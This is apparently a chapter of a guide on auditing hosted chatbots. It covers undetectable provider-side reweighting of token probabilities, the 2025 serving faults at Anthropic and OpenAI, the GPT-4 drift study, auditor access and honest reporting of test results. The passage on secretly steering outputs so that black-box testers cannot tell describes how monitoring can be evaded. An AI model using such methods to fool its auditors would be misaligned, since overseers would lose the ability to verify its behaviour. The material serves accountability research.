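*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves the general point. Let *P*(*w*) be the probability that a model's weights give to the next token *w*, and let *Q* be any other distribution over tokens the model could already produce. The provider can add log(*Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*)) to each token's score before sampling. The exponential in the sampling formula turns this addition into multiplication, so the token's new probability is *P*(*w*) × *Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*), which is *Q*(*w*). The service then behaves exactly like one whose weights produce *Q* directly. Service C uses this method, adding log(0.27/0.10) = 0.99 to one token's score and log(0.73/0.90) = −0.21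 to the other's.

The proof covers one prompt at a time, and a tester can rule out some candidates by asking other questions. Service B's high temperature would make its answers on every subject more random. If the API returns log probabilities, a tester could identify service D because each of its answers would have a probability near 100 percent. But a service with an elaborate enough hidden rule could match another system on every prompt the tester tried. Camargo argues only that a tester could not tell from the answers alone whether a provider was secretly steering them this way, and presents no evidence that any major provider does so.

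This is also why an alarm from one of the monitors described earlier doesn't show what caused it. Chauvin and colleagues list several possible causes, including compiler settings, routing errors and changes to the model.

Two faults from 2025 had nearly the same symptom. In August, some people who asked Claude questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers. That autumn, OpenAI's programming tool Codex sometimes switched languages mid-answer, and one explanation of some code ended in Korean. Anthropic traced its problem to misconfigured servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. OpenAI traced its problem to a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that the output fits a required format. Someone who had read about Claude's fault might have wrongly attributed the Korean text to the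 same cause.

### A decline that follows an update

Complaints about Codex had been growing since around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched a new model for it, GPT-5-Codex. The timing made the new model the obvious possible cause. OpenAI assigned a team to investigate full-time for a week, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline.

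They did find several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. Sessions were using compaction more often, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each round of compaction in a session. Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex. The language bug affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions. Changes in how people use a tool can make it seem worse even if the provider changes nothing, and a tester who looked only at the launch date would miss those changes.

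The team also ruled out some plausible causes. It tested whether two months of prompt changes or web search had contributed, and found that neither had. It also reviewed more than 100 code changes to the API behind Codex and found that the software had started adding two extra line breaks to each request, but these turned out not to matter. An outsider who noticed the line breaks would probably have concluded that they were the cause.

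Timing is weak evidence of cause, partly because providers make so many changes. If a provider makes unrelated changes at random, once every five days on average, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one falls in the three days before a decline.

OpenAI's investigation also missed a fault in the part of Codex that runs on users' own machines. An outside user reported it in January 2026, with a way to reproduce it and benchmark results. According to johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI had shipped the fault on 1 October in version 0.43.0, and the fix came a day after the report. OpenAI's team had tested every version from 0.40 onwards and found equal performance. An outsider could establish this cause because the program's code is public, unlike the software on OpenAI's servers. But the fault shipped too late to explain complaints from mid-September, so it was at most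 part of the cause.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. As with the Claude Code faults the following spring, Anthropic at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, and on 17 September it published *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which blamed three separate faults in its serving infrastructure:

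| Fault | Began in 2025 | Models affected | Where | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI | Fix deployed from 4 September, reaching the last platform by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's API | Change reversed on 2 September |
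| Faulty token selection | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's API | Change reversed for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

The routing fault sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a forthcoming version with a million-token context window. At first it affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour of 31 August. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change because it seemed ordinary.

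The fault was much rarer on other platforms. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 percent of the total. On Google's Vertex AI, they stayed below 0.0004 percent. Three testers using the same model on different platforms in the same week could have reached different conclusions, each correct for the platform tested.

The history of the token-selection fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPUs, one of several kinds of chip it uses to run Claude, occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. The software calculated probabilities with 16 bits but carried out some later steps with 32, so the most likely token could differ between steps. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when it rewrote the code, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. But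 the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

Reversing the August update stopped the fault, so a tester who blamed the update would have been right in one sense. But the update had exposed an older bug in a compiler, the software that translates a model's calculations into instructions for the chip. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method of selecting tokens. A tester who names a cause for this fault therefore has to specify whether they mean the update or the compiler bug.

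Even with access to its own servers, Anthropic found the faults hard to diagnose. The token-selection bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the company's evaluations missed the decline. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, which kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce.

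Anthropic could not reproduce the token-selection fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change for that model as a precaution. Around the same time, it also reversed the output-corruption change and began to correct the routing. An improvement in Sonnet 4's answers in September would therefore not show whether the model had ever had the token-selection fault.

Anthropic's public statements about the faults also changed. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, the company announced on 9 September that it had resolved two faults, the second of which had affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. On 12 September it added Opus 3. Five days later, in its full account, it described three faults and said only that the token-selection fault could have affected some Sonnet 4 requests. A journalist who had quoted the first notice would have reported as confirmed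 a cause that the company soon described as only possible.

### What 20 requests would have met

For 20 independent requests to Sonnet 4, the chance of meeting the routing fault at least once was 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰, where *p* is the share of requests misrouted:

| Platform and time | Share misrouted | Chance of at least one in 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's platform, early August | 0.8% | 15% |
| Anthropic's platform, worst hour of 31 August | 16% | 97% |
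| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 4% |
| Google Vertex AI | Below 0.0004% | Below 0.01% |

In early August, a tester would have needed 373 requests for a 95 percent chance of encountering the fault, but only 18 in the worst hour.

A tester can receive a misrouted answer without noticing the fault. If only one misrouted answer in four had been visibly worse, the chance of seeing a bad answer in 20 requests during the worst hour would have been 56 percent instead of 97 percent.

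The calculation also assumes independent requests, but Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. In the extreme case, all 20 requests go to the same server, and the chance of meeting the fault in the worst hour is only 16 percent. About five in six testers would then report no fault, and the rest would report it in all 20 requests. For the design effect, the correlation between requests is 1, so 20 requests provide only as much information as one.

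Spreading the requests across four accounts raises the chance of encountering the fault in the worst hour to 50 percent, if each account sends five requests and stays on the first server it reaches. Anthropic doesn't say whether the routing followed the conversation, the account or something else. If it followed the conversation, 20 new sessions would have had close to the original 97 percent chance of encountering the fault.

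Stickiness also makes it harder to compare percentages of users with percentages of requests. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted, although the share of requests misrouted never exceeded 16 percent.

A tester could have narrowed down the cause by comparing platforms. On the evening of 31 August, about 50 requests each to Anthropic's platform and Bedrock would probably have revealed a difference, if every misrouted answer was visibly worse. Since both platforms offered the same model, a difference would have suggested a fault in the servers rather than the weights. But it would not have shown whether that fault was the misrouting or the output corruption, because the corruption did not affect Bedrock and so could also have caused a difference. In early August, when the misrouting rates were 0.8 percent on Anthropic's platform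 and at most 0.18 percent on Bedrock, the same comparison would have needed about 2,000 requests to each platform.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of a changing chatbot, shows how easily a measured change can lead to a claim about its cause. It compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on several tasks, including deciding whether a number was prime. Accuracy on that task fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent in the first version of the paper and from 84.0 to 51.1 percent in the revised version.

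Both versions of the paper tested the same models, but on different sets of numbers. The first version used 500 primes, and the second added 500 composite numbers.

| Numbers tested | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---:|---:|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | About 70% | Nearly 100% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The middle row follows from the other two if the results for the primes stayed the same. In June, GPT-4 called almost every number composite, which looks like a total collapse when all the numbers tested are prime. A program that always answered "composite" would have scored 0 percent on the test with only primes and 50 percent on the test with equal numbers of primes and composites.

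The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor spotted this problem in the first version. For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they tested 500 composite numbers, excluding any with a factor below 30. The March model almost always called these numbers prime, and the June model almost always called them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both models were mostly guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

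Their wider objection was that behaviour differs from capability. In their account, a model gains its abilities in a long, expensive first stage of training. Providers then regularly adjust its behaviour with cheaper fine-tuning, which can bring out an ability or suppress it. A worse score after an update may therefore mean that the model still has an ability but no longer uses it in response to that prompt. They made a similar point about the paper's programming test, which checked whether the output ran as it stood, not whether the code was correct. The June model lost marks on this test for adding text around its code.

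The revised score of 84 percent is weaker evidence than it seems that the March model could do the task. Chen and colleagues chose their composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would also have scored about 84 percent. GPT-4 may not have used this rule, but it could have reached that score without a better one.

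Other results in the revised paper are harder to explain as guessing. On the prime test, an instruction to think step by step raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 percent in March. In June it made almost no difference, and the average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to about 4. On a second arithmetic task, counting the numbers in a short range that have a certain property, accuracy fell from 83.6 percent in March to 35.2 percent in June. Step-by-step reasoning added 56.6 percentage points on this task in March but only 3.2 in June.

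The best-supported explanation is that the June model scored lower because it had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning when asked. This is a change in behaviour, and the study doesn't show whether the model also lost ability, because it doesn't show whether the model could still have solved the problems with a prompt that got it to reason. GPT-3.5's score on the primes task rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent, which doesn't fit a general decline.

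Many users believed that OpenAI had deliberately weakened GPT-4 to save money. OpenAI denied it, and Narayanan and Kapoor reported that Zaharia, who co-wrote the study, had confirmed that the paper made no such claim. James Zou, another co-author, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). The researchers knew that they were comparing two different snapshots, but someone who re-tests a chatbot through an app often doesn't know whether the snapshot has changed.

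### Ranking the evidence for a cause

Evidence about causes varies in strength. This rough ranking runs from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The behaviour changed soon after a known event | Many other changes may have happened at the same time |
| Controlled variation of inputs | Something in the input affects the answer | A harmless edit may have just as large an effect |
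| Reproduction on open weights | The weights can produce the behaviour without the provider's servers | The service may produce it in another way |
| A matching changelog | The provider changed a relevant component at the right time | The changelog may omit other changes |
| The provider's confirmation | Someone with access to the system names a cause | The account may be incomplete, self-interested or later revised |
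| Internal logs | Which model, server and settings handled each request | Engineers may find a correlation and mistake it for a cause |

The order can change with the details. For example, a careful experiment on inputs is better evidence than a company's vague statement that it is always improving its service.

Varying the inputs works best when the suspected cause is in the input. Suppose a journalist suspects that a chatbot makes more mistakes for people who mention being immigrants. The journalist adds that detail to 100 questions, and 14 answers change. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that such a result means little without a comparison, because models can react to any edit. If a meaningless change, such as an extra blank line, also alters 12 of the 100 answers, the journalist has little reason to blame the mention of immigration. Even a clear effect would not show whether the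 weights, the system prompt or a filter produced it.

Asking the chatbot to explain itself does not establish the cause. Casper, Ezell and colleagues note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

If a company's chatbot runs a published model, the journalist can test the cause more directly by downloading the model and asking it the same questions. If the downloaded copy gives the same wrong deadline at the same rate, the weights are enough to explain the error. If it doesn't, the company's prompt, search tool or servers are more likely the source. For a closed model, an experiment on an open one can show only that a mechanism is plausible. The Thinking Machines Lab's work on batch sizes is strong evidence about how answers can vary at temperature zero, but it can't establish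 why ChatGPT gave a particular answer.

A changelog is most convincing when it matches something the tester had already found. For example, a monitor detected a change at Together AI on the day the company redirected a Mistral model, and the changelog entry named a component that could easily have produced the alarm. An entry on the same date that said only "performance improvements" would have been much weaker evidence.

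A provider can confirm a cause using information that outsiders can't get, but it may have an interest in the answer. Physics researchers who found daily rhythms in GPT-4o suggested that providers might use cheaper methods at busy times. Anthropic stated in its September 2025 account that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, but that statement covers only Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can check it. Its account of the three faults is more credible because it contains dates, rates and embarrassing admissions.

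Internal logs are the strongest evidence on the list. During the Codex investigation, Tibo and the team built a feedback tool that let them trace a reported conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that handled it. They also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. A log can show that bad answers came disproportionately from one group of servers, but those servers may also have received harder questions. Sending the same questions to those servers and to others would show whether the servers or the questions were responsible.

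### Providers that don't explain

For many suspected changes, testers never learn more than the date of the alarm. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers whose endpoints appeared to have changed to confirm and describe the changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

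A company may not reply because it hasn't found the relevant records or because the right person hasn't seen the message, so its silence is not an admission. Nebius's answer makes an update a more plausible explanation for its alarms, but it doesn't confirm any particular update. The researchers could report when the outputs shifted and that the companies had not explained why, and they left the cause open.

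A company is less likely to refuse to answer a narrow question. If a tester asks "Did you change the model?", the company can reply with a general statement about continuous improvement. The tester could instead give the IDs and times of two requests and ask whether the same weights and system prompt handled both. Answering that would require the company to disclose much less, and the answer would be more useful.

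### What deeper access would add

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, partly because a black-box auditor can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a question, the auditor can't remove any filter to find out whether the model would have answered. Outside-the-box access to deployment records and other documents would help the auditor trace the problem to its source.

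An auditor might want to know whether a model panders to users' politics. A black-box auditor can only try many conversations and look for signs of pandering. A white-box auditor could also test whether a classifier can tell from the model's internal activity if the user has said they are liberal or conservative. If no classifier could, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to this information.

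*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box tests, partly because they don't depend on how a system works inside. Because of this, the same test still works after the provider changes any part of the system, but it can't identify what changed.

Access to the weights may not be the most useful kind of access for explaining changes in a hosted service. An auditor with a copy of Sonnet 4's weights in August 2025 would have found nothing wrong, because the faults were in routing, server configuration and token selection. Deployment records would have helped far more. Camargo proposes that providers publish hashes of the weights, system prompt, sampling settings and other components, and keep a tamper-evident log of changes to them. Auditors could then see which components had changed between March and June without reading their contents. If both the system prompt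 and the filters had changed, auditors would still have to test which one caused the difference.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator with deeper access could leak trade secrets or misuse a version of a model that has no safeguards. Even log probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Companies also need staff to set up and supervise the access. Server logs contain other people's conversations, which was also a problem for Anthropic's own engineers.

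Some of these risks are manageable. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through a special interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, or work in a secure room at the company. They point to nuclear inspectors and financial auditors, who already handle sensitive information under strict rules. But they doubt that companies will offer such access unless the law requires it, since an audit could expose poor performance or create legal liability.

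Access has improved since then, but unevenly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access still depends on the developer's discretion and often consists only of an API. The exceptions include tests by the US and UK governments' AI institutes and pilot projects with two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research. Even those evaluators have faced limits. METR said it had "limited access to information" that was important for interpreting its results on OpenAI's o3 (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2026). According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

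The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) address the security of this access, drawing on discussions with 39 experts. Google, which supported that project, is one of the companies that would have to grant the access.

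Most of this work concerns dangerous capabilities, often before a model's release. It would do little to help a journalist find out why a chatbot's answers changed between March and June. However, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to a model after newer versions replace it, which would let someone compare the old and new models on the same day.

Such access is also less useful if the company can end it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) considers whether a provider can withdraw a team's access and whether the team can rerun its tests. It rates ten African evaluation projects, and counts a team's control as only "partial" if the team designs and publishes its own tests but depends on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. By that standard, an outside tester of a hosted model has partial control at best.

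## Write the limits into the report

An outside tester can't remove most of these limits, but can keep claims within them. Suppose a team of reporters asks a chatbot for one Ohio town's voter registration deadline. Between 4 and 6 March 2026 they open 40 fresh sessions in the public web app, all on one free account, and 14 of the answers give a wrong date. That is 35 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of 22 to 50 percent. Eleven of the 14 give the deadline for the previous election. On 9 March the reporters send the transcripts to the company, which replies on 18 March that it corrected the problem the day before. They publish on 27 March without testing again.

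### Wording each kind of claim

These data support several claims, but small changes in wording would turn each one into a claim that they don't support:

| Kind of claim | Overclaim | Accurate replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The chatbot misinforms voters. | Between 4 and 6 March 2026, the chatbot's web app gave our reporters a wrong registration deadline for one Ohio town. |
| Existence | The chatbot never tells people that they can't register. | None of our 40 sessions produced such an answer, but we can't rule out a rate of up to about 7 percent. |
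| Rate | The chatbot is wrong 35 percent of the time. | On one free account, 14 of 40 fresh sessions gave a wrong answer to this question (35 percent; 95 percent interval 22 to 50 percent). |
| Rate | One in three voters who ask will get the wrong deadline. | We don't know how often voters get a wrong deadline. They may live elsewhere, word the question differently or have saved memories. |
| Cause | Outdated training data causes the errors. | Eleven of the 14 wrong answers gave the previous election's deadline. Outdated training data could explain this, and so could an old web page. We tested neither explanation. |
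| Present-day | The chatbot is still giving the wrong deadline. | The chatbot gave a wrong deadline in early March. We have not tested it since 6 March. |
| Present-day | The company has fixed the problem. | The company says it corrected the problem on 17 March. We have not checked. |

Many overclaims come from using the present tense. "The chatbot gives" describes the service on the day someone reads the article, but a test only supports "the chatbot gave." "Can" is safer but tells readers little by itself. "The chatbot can give a wrong deadline" would be true after 1 error in 40 sessions or after 39, so the article should also give the number of errors and sessions.

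The reporters should also explain that the 95 percent interval, 22 to 50 percent, covers only chance differences between sessions. Readers who see "95 percent" may well assume that the range also covers other towns, wordings and accounts.

### An abstract before and after

Here is an invented abstract that overclaims from the same test:

> **AI chatbot misinforms one in three voters.** Millions of people now rely on AI for election information. We tested a leading AI model and found that it gives voters the wrong registration deadline 35 percent of the time. The model's outdated training data causes these errors, and the company has failed to correct them. More than a third of the voters who consult the chatbot are therefore at risk of losing their vote. Our findings prove that AI models cannot answer basic questions about elections. As with all research on language models, results may vary.

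An accurate version would read:

> **A chatbot's answers about one voter registration deadline, March 2026.** Between 4 and 6 March 2026, we asked a chatbot for the voter registration deadline in one Ohio town. We used the public web app, one free account with memory turned off, one wording of the question and a fresh session for each of 40 trials. Fourteen answers gave a wrong date (35 percent; 95 percent interval 22 to 50 percent), and wrong dates appeared on all three days. The interval covers chance variation between sessions, but not differences between towns, wordings or accounts. Eleven of the wrong answers gave the previous election's deadline. Outdated training data or an old web page could explain this, but we tested neither. The app did not show which model version answered. The company told us it corrected the problem on 17 March. We have not retested since 6 March, so we do not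 know whether the error still occurs.

The second version is longer, mainly because it describes the test. It drops the conclusion about AI models in general, which one question to one product can't support. It also says the test was of a chatbot reached through a web app, instead of "a leading AI model". *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (2026), a medical study of nutrition advice, likewise compares chatbot products as configured in their public interfaces, rather than the underlying models alone.

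If an editor allows only two sentences, the reporters could write, "In 40 sessions between 4 and 6 March, a chatbot gave a wrong registration deadline for one Ohio town 14 times. The company says it has since corrected the problem, but we have not checked whether it has." Even a headline can be accurate, such as "Chatbot gave wrong voter registration date in 14 of 40 tests in March."

### Useful and empty limitation statements

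The first abstract ends with a limitation, "results may vary", but readers can't tell which results or by how much. Published papers contain similar statements. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, had the model DeepSeek-R1 write formal specifications, which are precise descriptions of what a program should do. In their limitations section, they point out that hosted services often run behind proprietary APIs and that it is difficult to know what internal changes may occur over time. This is true of any study of a hosted model, so it doesn't help readers decide which of the paper's findings to trust less.

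The paper is more informative elsewhere, giving the model version, dated 20 January 2025, and the temperature, 0.7. In the limitations section, the researchers report that the new results broadly matched earlier ones from GPT-4, and warn that their expectations from that earlier work may have biased how they read the new results. That warning is useful because it concerns a particular conclusion of this study. The statement about hidden updates could have been as specific. For example, the researchers could have given the first and last dates of collection, repeated a few of the first requests on the last day, and reported how many results still agreed.

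*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), a study of security weaknesses in language models, describes its results as a snapshot from 20 August to 10 September 2025. Schwarz collected them through text-only sessions with default settings, using a fresh session for each trial. The paper names the models and warns against applying the results to all current or future versions. If a provider announces that it changed one of these models on 15 September, the dates show that the results came before the change.

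Even this statement leaves gaps. Readers can't tell from "default settings" what the values were, and gpt-4o and gemini-2.0-flash are undated names. A service can change within three weeks, so readers would need the date of each experiment to know which results came before a change in early September.

Facchini found that GPT-4.1's answers had changed over a year, but explains that it's impossible to tell from the outputs whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or silently substituted another one. Facchini therefore claims only that the answers returned under that identifier changed, not why. This is better than a general warning about hidden updates because it names the remaining explanations and limits the main claim to what holds under both.

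Facchini's abstract is less careful. It states that "the same model" showed a different pattern of bias a year later, which assumes that the model had not been replaced. "The same identifier" would have been accurate. Many readers see only the abstract, so its wording has to reflect the limits described later in the paper.

It also helps to name the conclusions that readers are most likely to draw by mistake. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis health advice* (2026) scored five chatbots on 61 questions. It concludes that its findings describe responses from a five-day period and do not establish stable rankings or repeatable performance. This warning is worth including because readers who see a table of scores for five products are likely to rank them. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic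 information* (2026) similarly warns against reading its results as permanent rankings of the hidden models.

A tester can check a limitation statement by imagining it in someone else's paper. If it would fit there unchanged, it probably needs a date, a number or the name of the claim it weakens.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

The most detailed guidance discussed here was written by 22 software engineering researchers. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025, last revised in June 2026) separates what researchers must do from what they should do. Researchers must report the exact model or tool version, the date of the study and every setting they chose that affects the output. They should also report default values and any fingerprint. An example in the guidelines gives the version, hosting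 service, temperature, token limit, seed, date and fingerprint in three sentences, about 50 words in total.

The guidelines also require a paper to state whether the researchers checked that their results hold for other models or at other times. Baltes and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements over time and including an open model as a baseline, so that others can repeat at least part of the study after the hosted model is no longer available.

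Baltes and colleagues criticise lists of threats that mention randomness or bias without showing how these affected the study. They advise reviewers that a formulaic limitations section may justify a major revision. They consider a missing version or setting a minor problem that authors can normally correct, which is reasonable if the authors saved the information and forgot to report it. If they never saved the served-model string, they can't add it in revision, and the reviewer should ask them to weaken the claim instead.

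In medicine, *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies*, published in 2025, introduced CHART, a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems. Its developers consulted 531 people in a formal consensus process. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a copy that one research team filled in for its own study, shows that researchers have to report the route of access, full date, city and country for their queries. They also have to state whether they used separate chat sessions and provide all of the chatbot's output.

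The two sets of guidance complement each other. The software guidelines don't list location as a minimum requirement, although a chatbot may answer differently in another region. A tester who has kept a full log entry for each trial can follow both sets with little extra work.

Researchers don't always report what such checklists ask for. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) checked 23 studies of kidney medicine against another medical checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, and found that the studies often left out details of the model's implementation and the prompts. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 72 security and software engineering papers that found at least one pitfall specific to language models in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7 percent of the pitfalls the reviewers found.

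### Telling the provider before publication

A tester who finds a weakness in a safeguard should normally report it to the provider privately and allow time for a repair. Publishing the method immediately could help people misuse it while it still works. The wrong registration deadline is different because nobody can exploit it and a delay could keep people from voting. The reporters were right to notify the company within three days. They could have told the county election office at the same time, since it could warn voters without waiting for the company.

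In *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies need better ways to receive such reports from outsiders. They propose disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and borrow from bug bounties, in which software companies reward people who report security problems. The programmes would include safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action. Longpre and colleagues also want shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone the flaw may affect, because some flaws carry over from one provider's system to another's. The wrong deadline, for example, might appear in several chatbots' answers if they all found it on the same old web page.

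A public report of a safeguard weakness should leave out the working inputs and any harmful output. It can usually include the dates, the interface, the model identifier, the general type of weakness, and the numbers of attempts and successes. Schwarz divided the material for *Unvalidated Trust* this way, publishing the protocol, the scoring rules, summary figures, and prompts stripped of sensitive details. Only the affected providers and, under confidentiality, peer reviewers can obtain the full transcripts.

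This makes the finding harder for the public to check. An independent expert can help by reviewing the full material, and the report should state whether anyone has done so. Schwarz also offers reviewers and providers a cryptographic commitment, a code that lets them confirm they all received the same unmodified files. A tester could print a hash of the archive in the public report, so anyone can check that the files are unchanged if the tester releases them years later.

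The report should also record what happened after the disclosure. The reporters' record would look like this:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 March | 14 of 40 answers give a wrong deadline | Saved transcripts |
| 9 March | The reporters send the transcripts and times to the company | Copy of the email |
| 17 March | The company corrects the problem | The company's word only |
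| 18 March | The company replies, without naming a cause | Copy of the reply |
| 27 March | The reporters publish without a re-test | |

The reporters should date the company's reply and the repair separately, and give a source for the repair date. If the company had not answered, they should write that it "had not replied by 27 March", because "refused to comment" would imply a decision they know nothing about. If the company had answered that it could not reproduce the error, they should ask how many times it tried and through which interface, and print the answer. In the section on disclosure, Schwarz reports that the affected providers were contacted, but not when, or whether they replied or repaired anything, so readers can't tell which weaknesses the providers had dealt with by publication.

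### When to mark a result for re-testing

A report can include a date after which readers should not rely on it without a new test. Facchini gives the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring. The result serves as evidence for up to a year.

A yearly audit is easy to plan and enforce, since an official only has to check the date. It may work well for software that changes only when the employer decides to update it. But if a hiring tool relies on a hosted model, the model's provider could redirect the model's name to a successor a month after the audit, and the employer could keep using the old result for eleven more months.

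Facchini's proposal to repeat the audit after any change of model would avoid this gap. Organisations that use a hosted model would test again after a retirement notice, an announced redirect or a changed fingerprint. Under this rule, an audit of gemini-3.7-flash would have needed repeating on 8 October 2026, when Google began sending requests for that model to another one.

Re-testing when a model changes depends on someone noticing the change. In Facchini's audit, Claude Fable 5.1 gave noticeably different results after five weeks, although its served-model string stayed the same, so a rule based on model names would not have triggered a re-test. It makes sense to re-test after a known change or on a fixed date, whichever comes first.

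The tester can choose the fixed date by deciding how much risk of an unnoticed change is acceptable. Rearranging the earlier formula for the chance of a change gives the number of years until that chance reaches *q*, if a service changes *r* times a year on average:

*t* = −ln(1 − *q*) / *r*

The monitoring study of 189 endpoints found an average of 0.86 changes a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one change reaches 10 percent after about 45 days. At the 2.4 changes a year found in the later study of cheaper endpoints, it reaches 10 percent after about 16 days. These averages may not apply to a particular chatbot, but both suggest that a year is a long time to rely on one test of a hosted model.

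Some studies build the re-test into their design. *Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models* (2026) put the same questions to ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepSeek in 2025 and again in 2026, while the medical guidance used to judge the answers stayed largely the same. Voter registration deadlines change, so the reporters should also test again for each new election, even if they have no reason to think the chatbot has changed.

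A result that is due for a re-test may still be right. If the company replaced its model on 19 May, the reporters could add a note to their article: "The company has replaced the model since our test in March. We have not tested the new one."

### Worthless results and routine disclaimers

A result that covers one town and one account over three days can still be useful, even though the service may have changed since. People often act on evidence that may be out of date. For example, a restaurant inspection describes a kitchen on one day, but customers still want to know what it found.

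The reporters' result is strong enough to disprove any claim that the chatbot reliably gave the right deadline in early March. Even the bottom of the interval, 22 percent, means an error in more than one session in five under the test conditions. That would justify a warning from the county election office, which would cost very little, but not ranking this chatbot below a competitor in November. Stating the limits lets readers decide which uses of the result are reasonable. Baltes and colleagues likewise do not think a study should be disqualified because nobody can reproduce its exact outputs.

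The opposite objection is that disclaimers let testers get away with poor work. A tester could ask a few questions on one account, add a paragraph about hidden updates and publish. This is a serious problem that honest wording doesn't solve. Baltes and colleagues write that the randomness of language models "cannot excuse dismissing reproducibility", and the same applies to hidden changes by the provider.

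A limitations section is more useful when it separates the limits that the tester could have removed from those that nobody outside the company could. The reporters could not find out which weights were running, but they could have opened a second account and asked about a few more towns in an afternoon. The section should explain why the testers did not take such steps, and an editor or reviewer who finds the reason weak should ask for the extra work before publication.

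The missing re-test is the hardest omission to excuse. The company had told the reporters that it had fixed the problem, and they had nine days to check. If the error rate had still been only 22 percent, 13 fresh sessions would have had about a 96 percent chance of giving at least one wrong deadline. The rewritten abstract discloses that nobody ran them, but voters reading it on 27 March would still not know whether to trust the chatbot.
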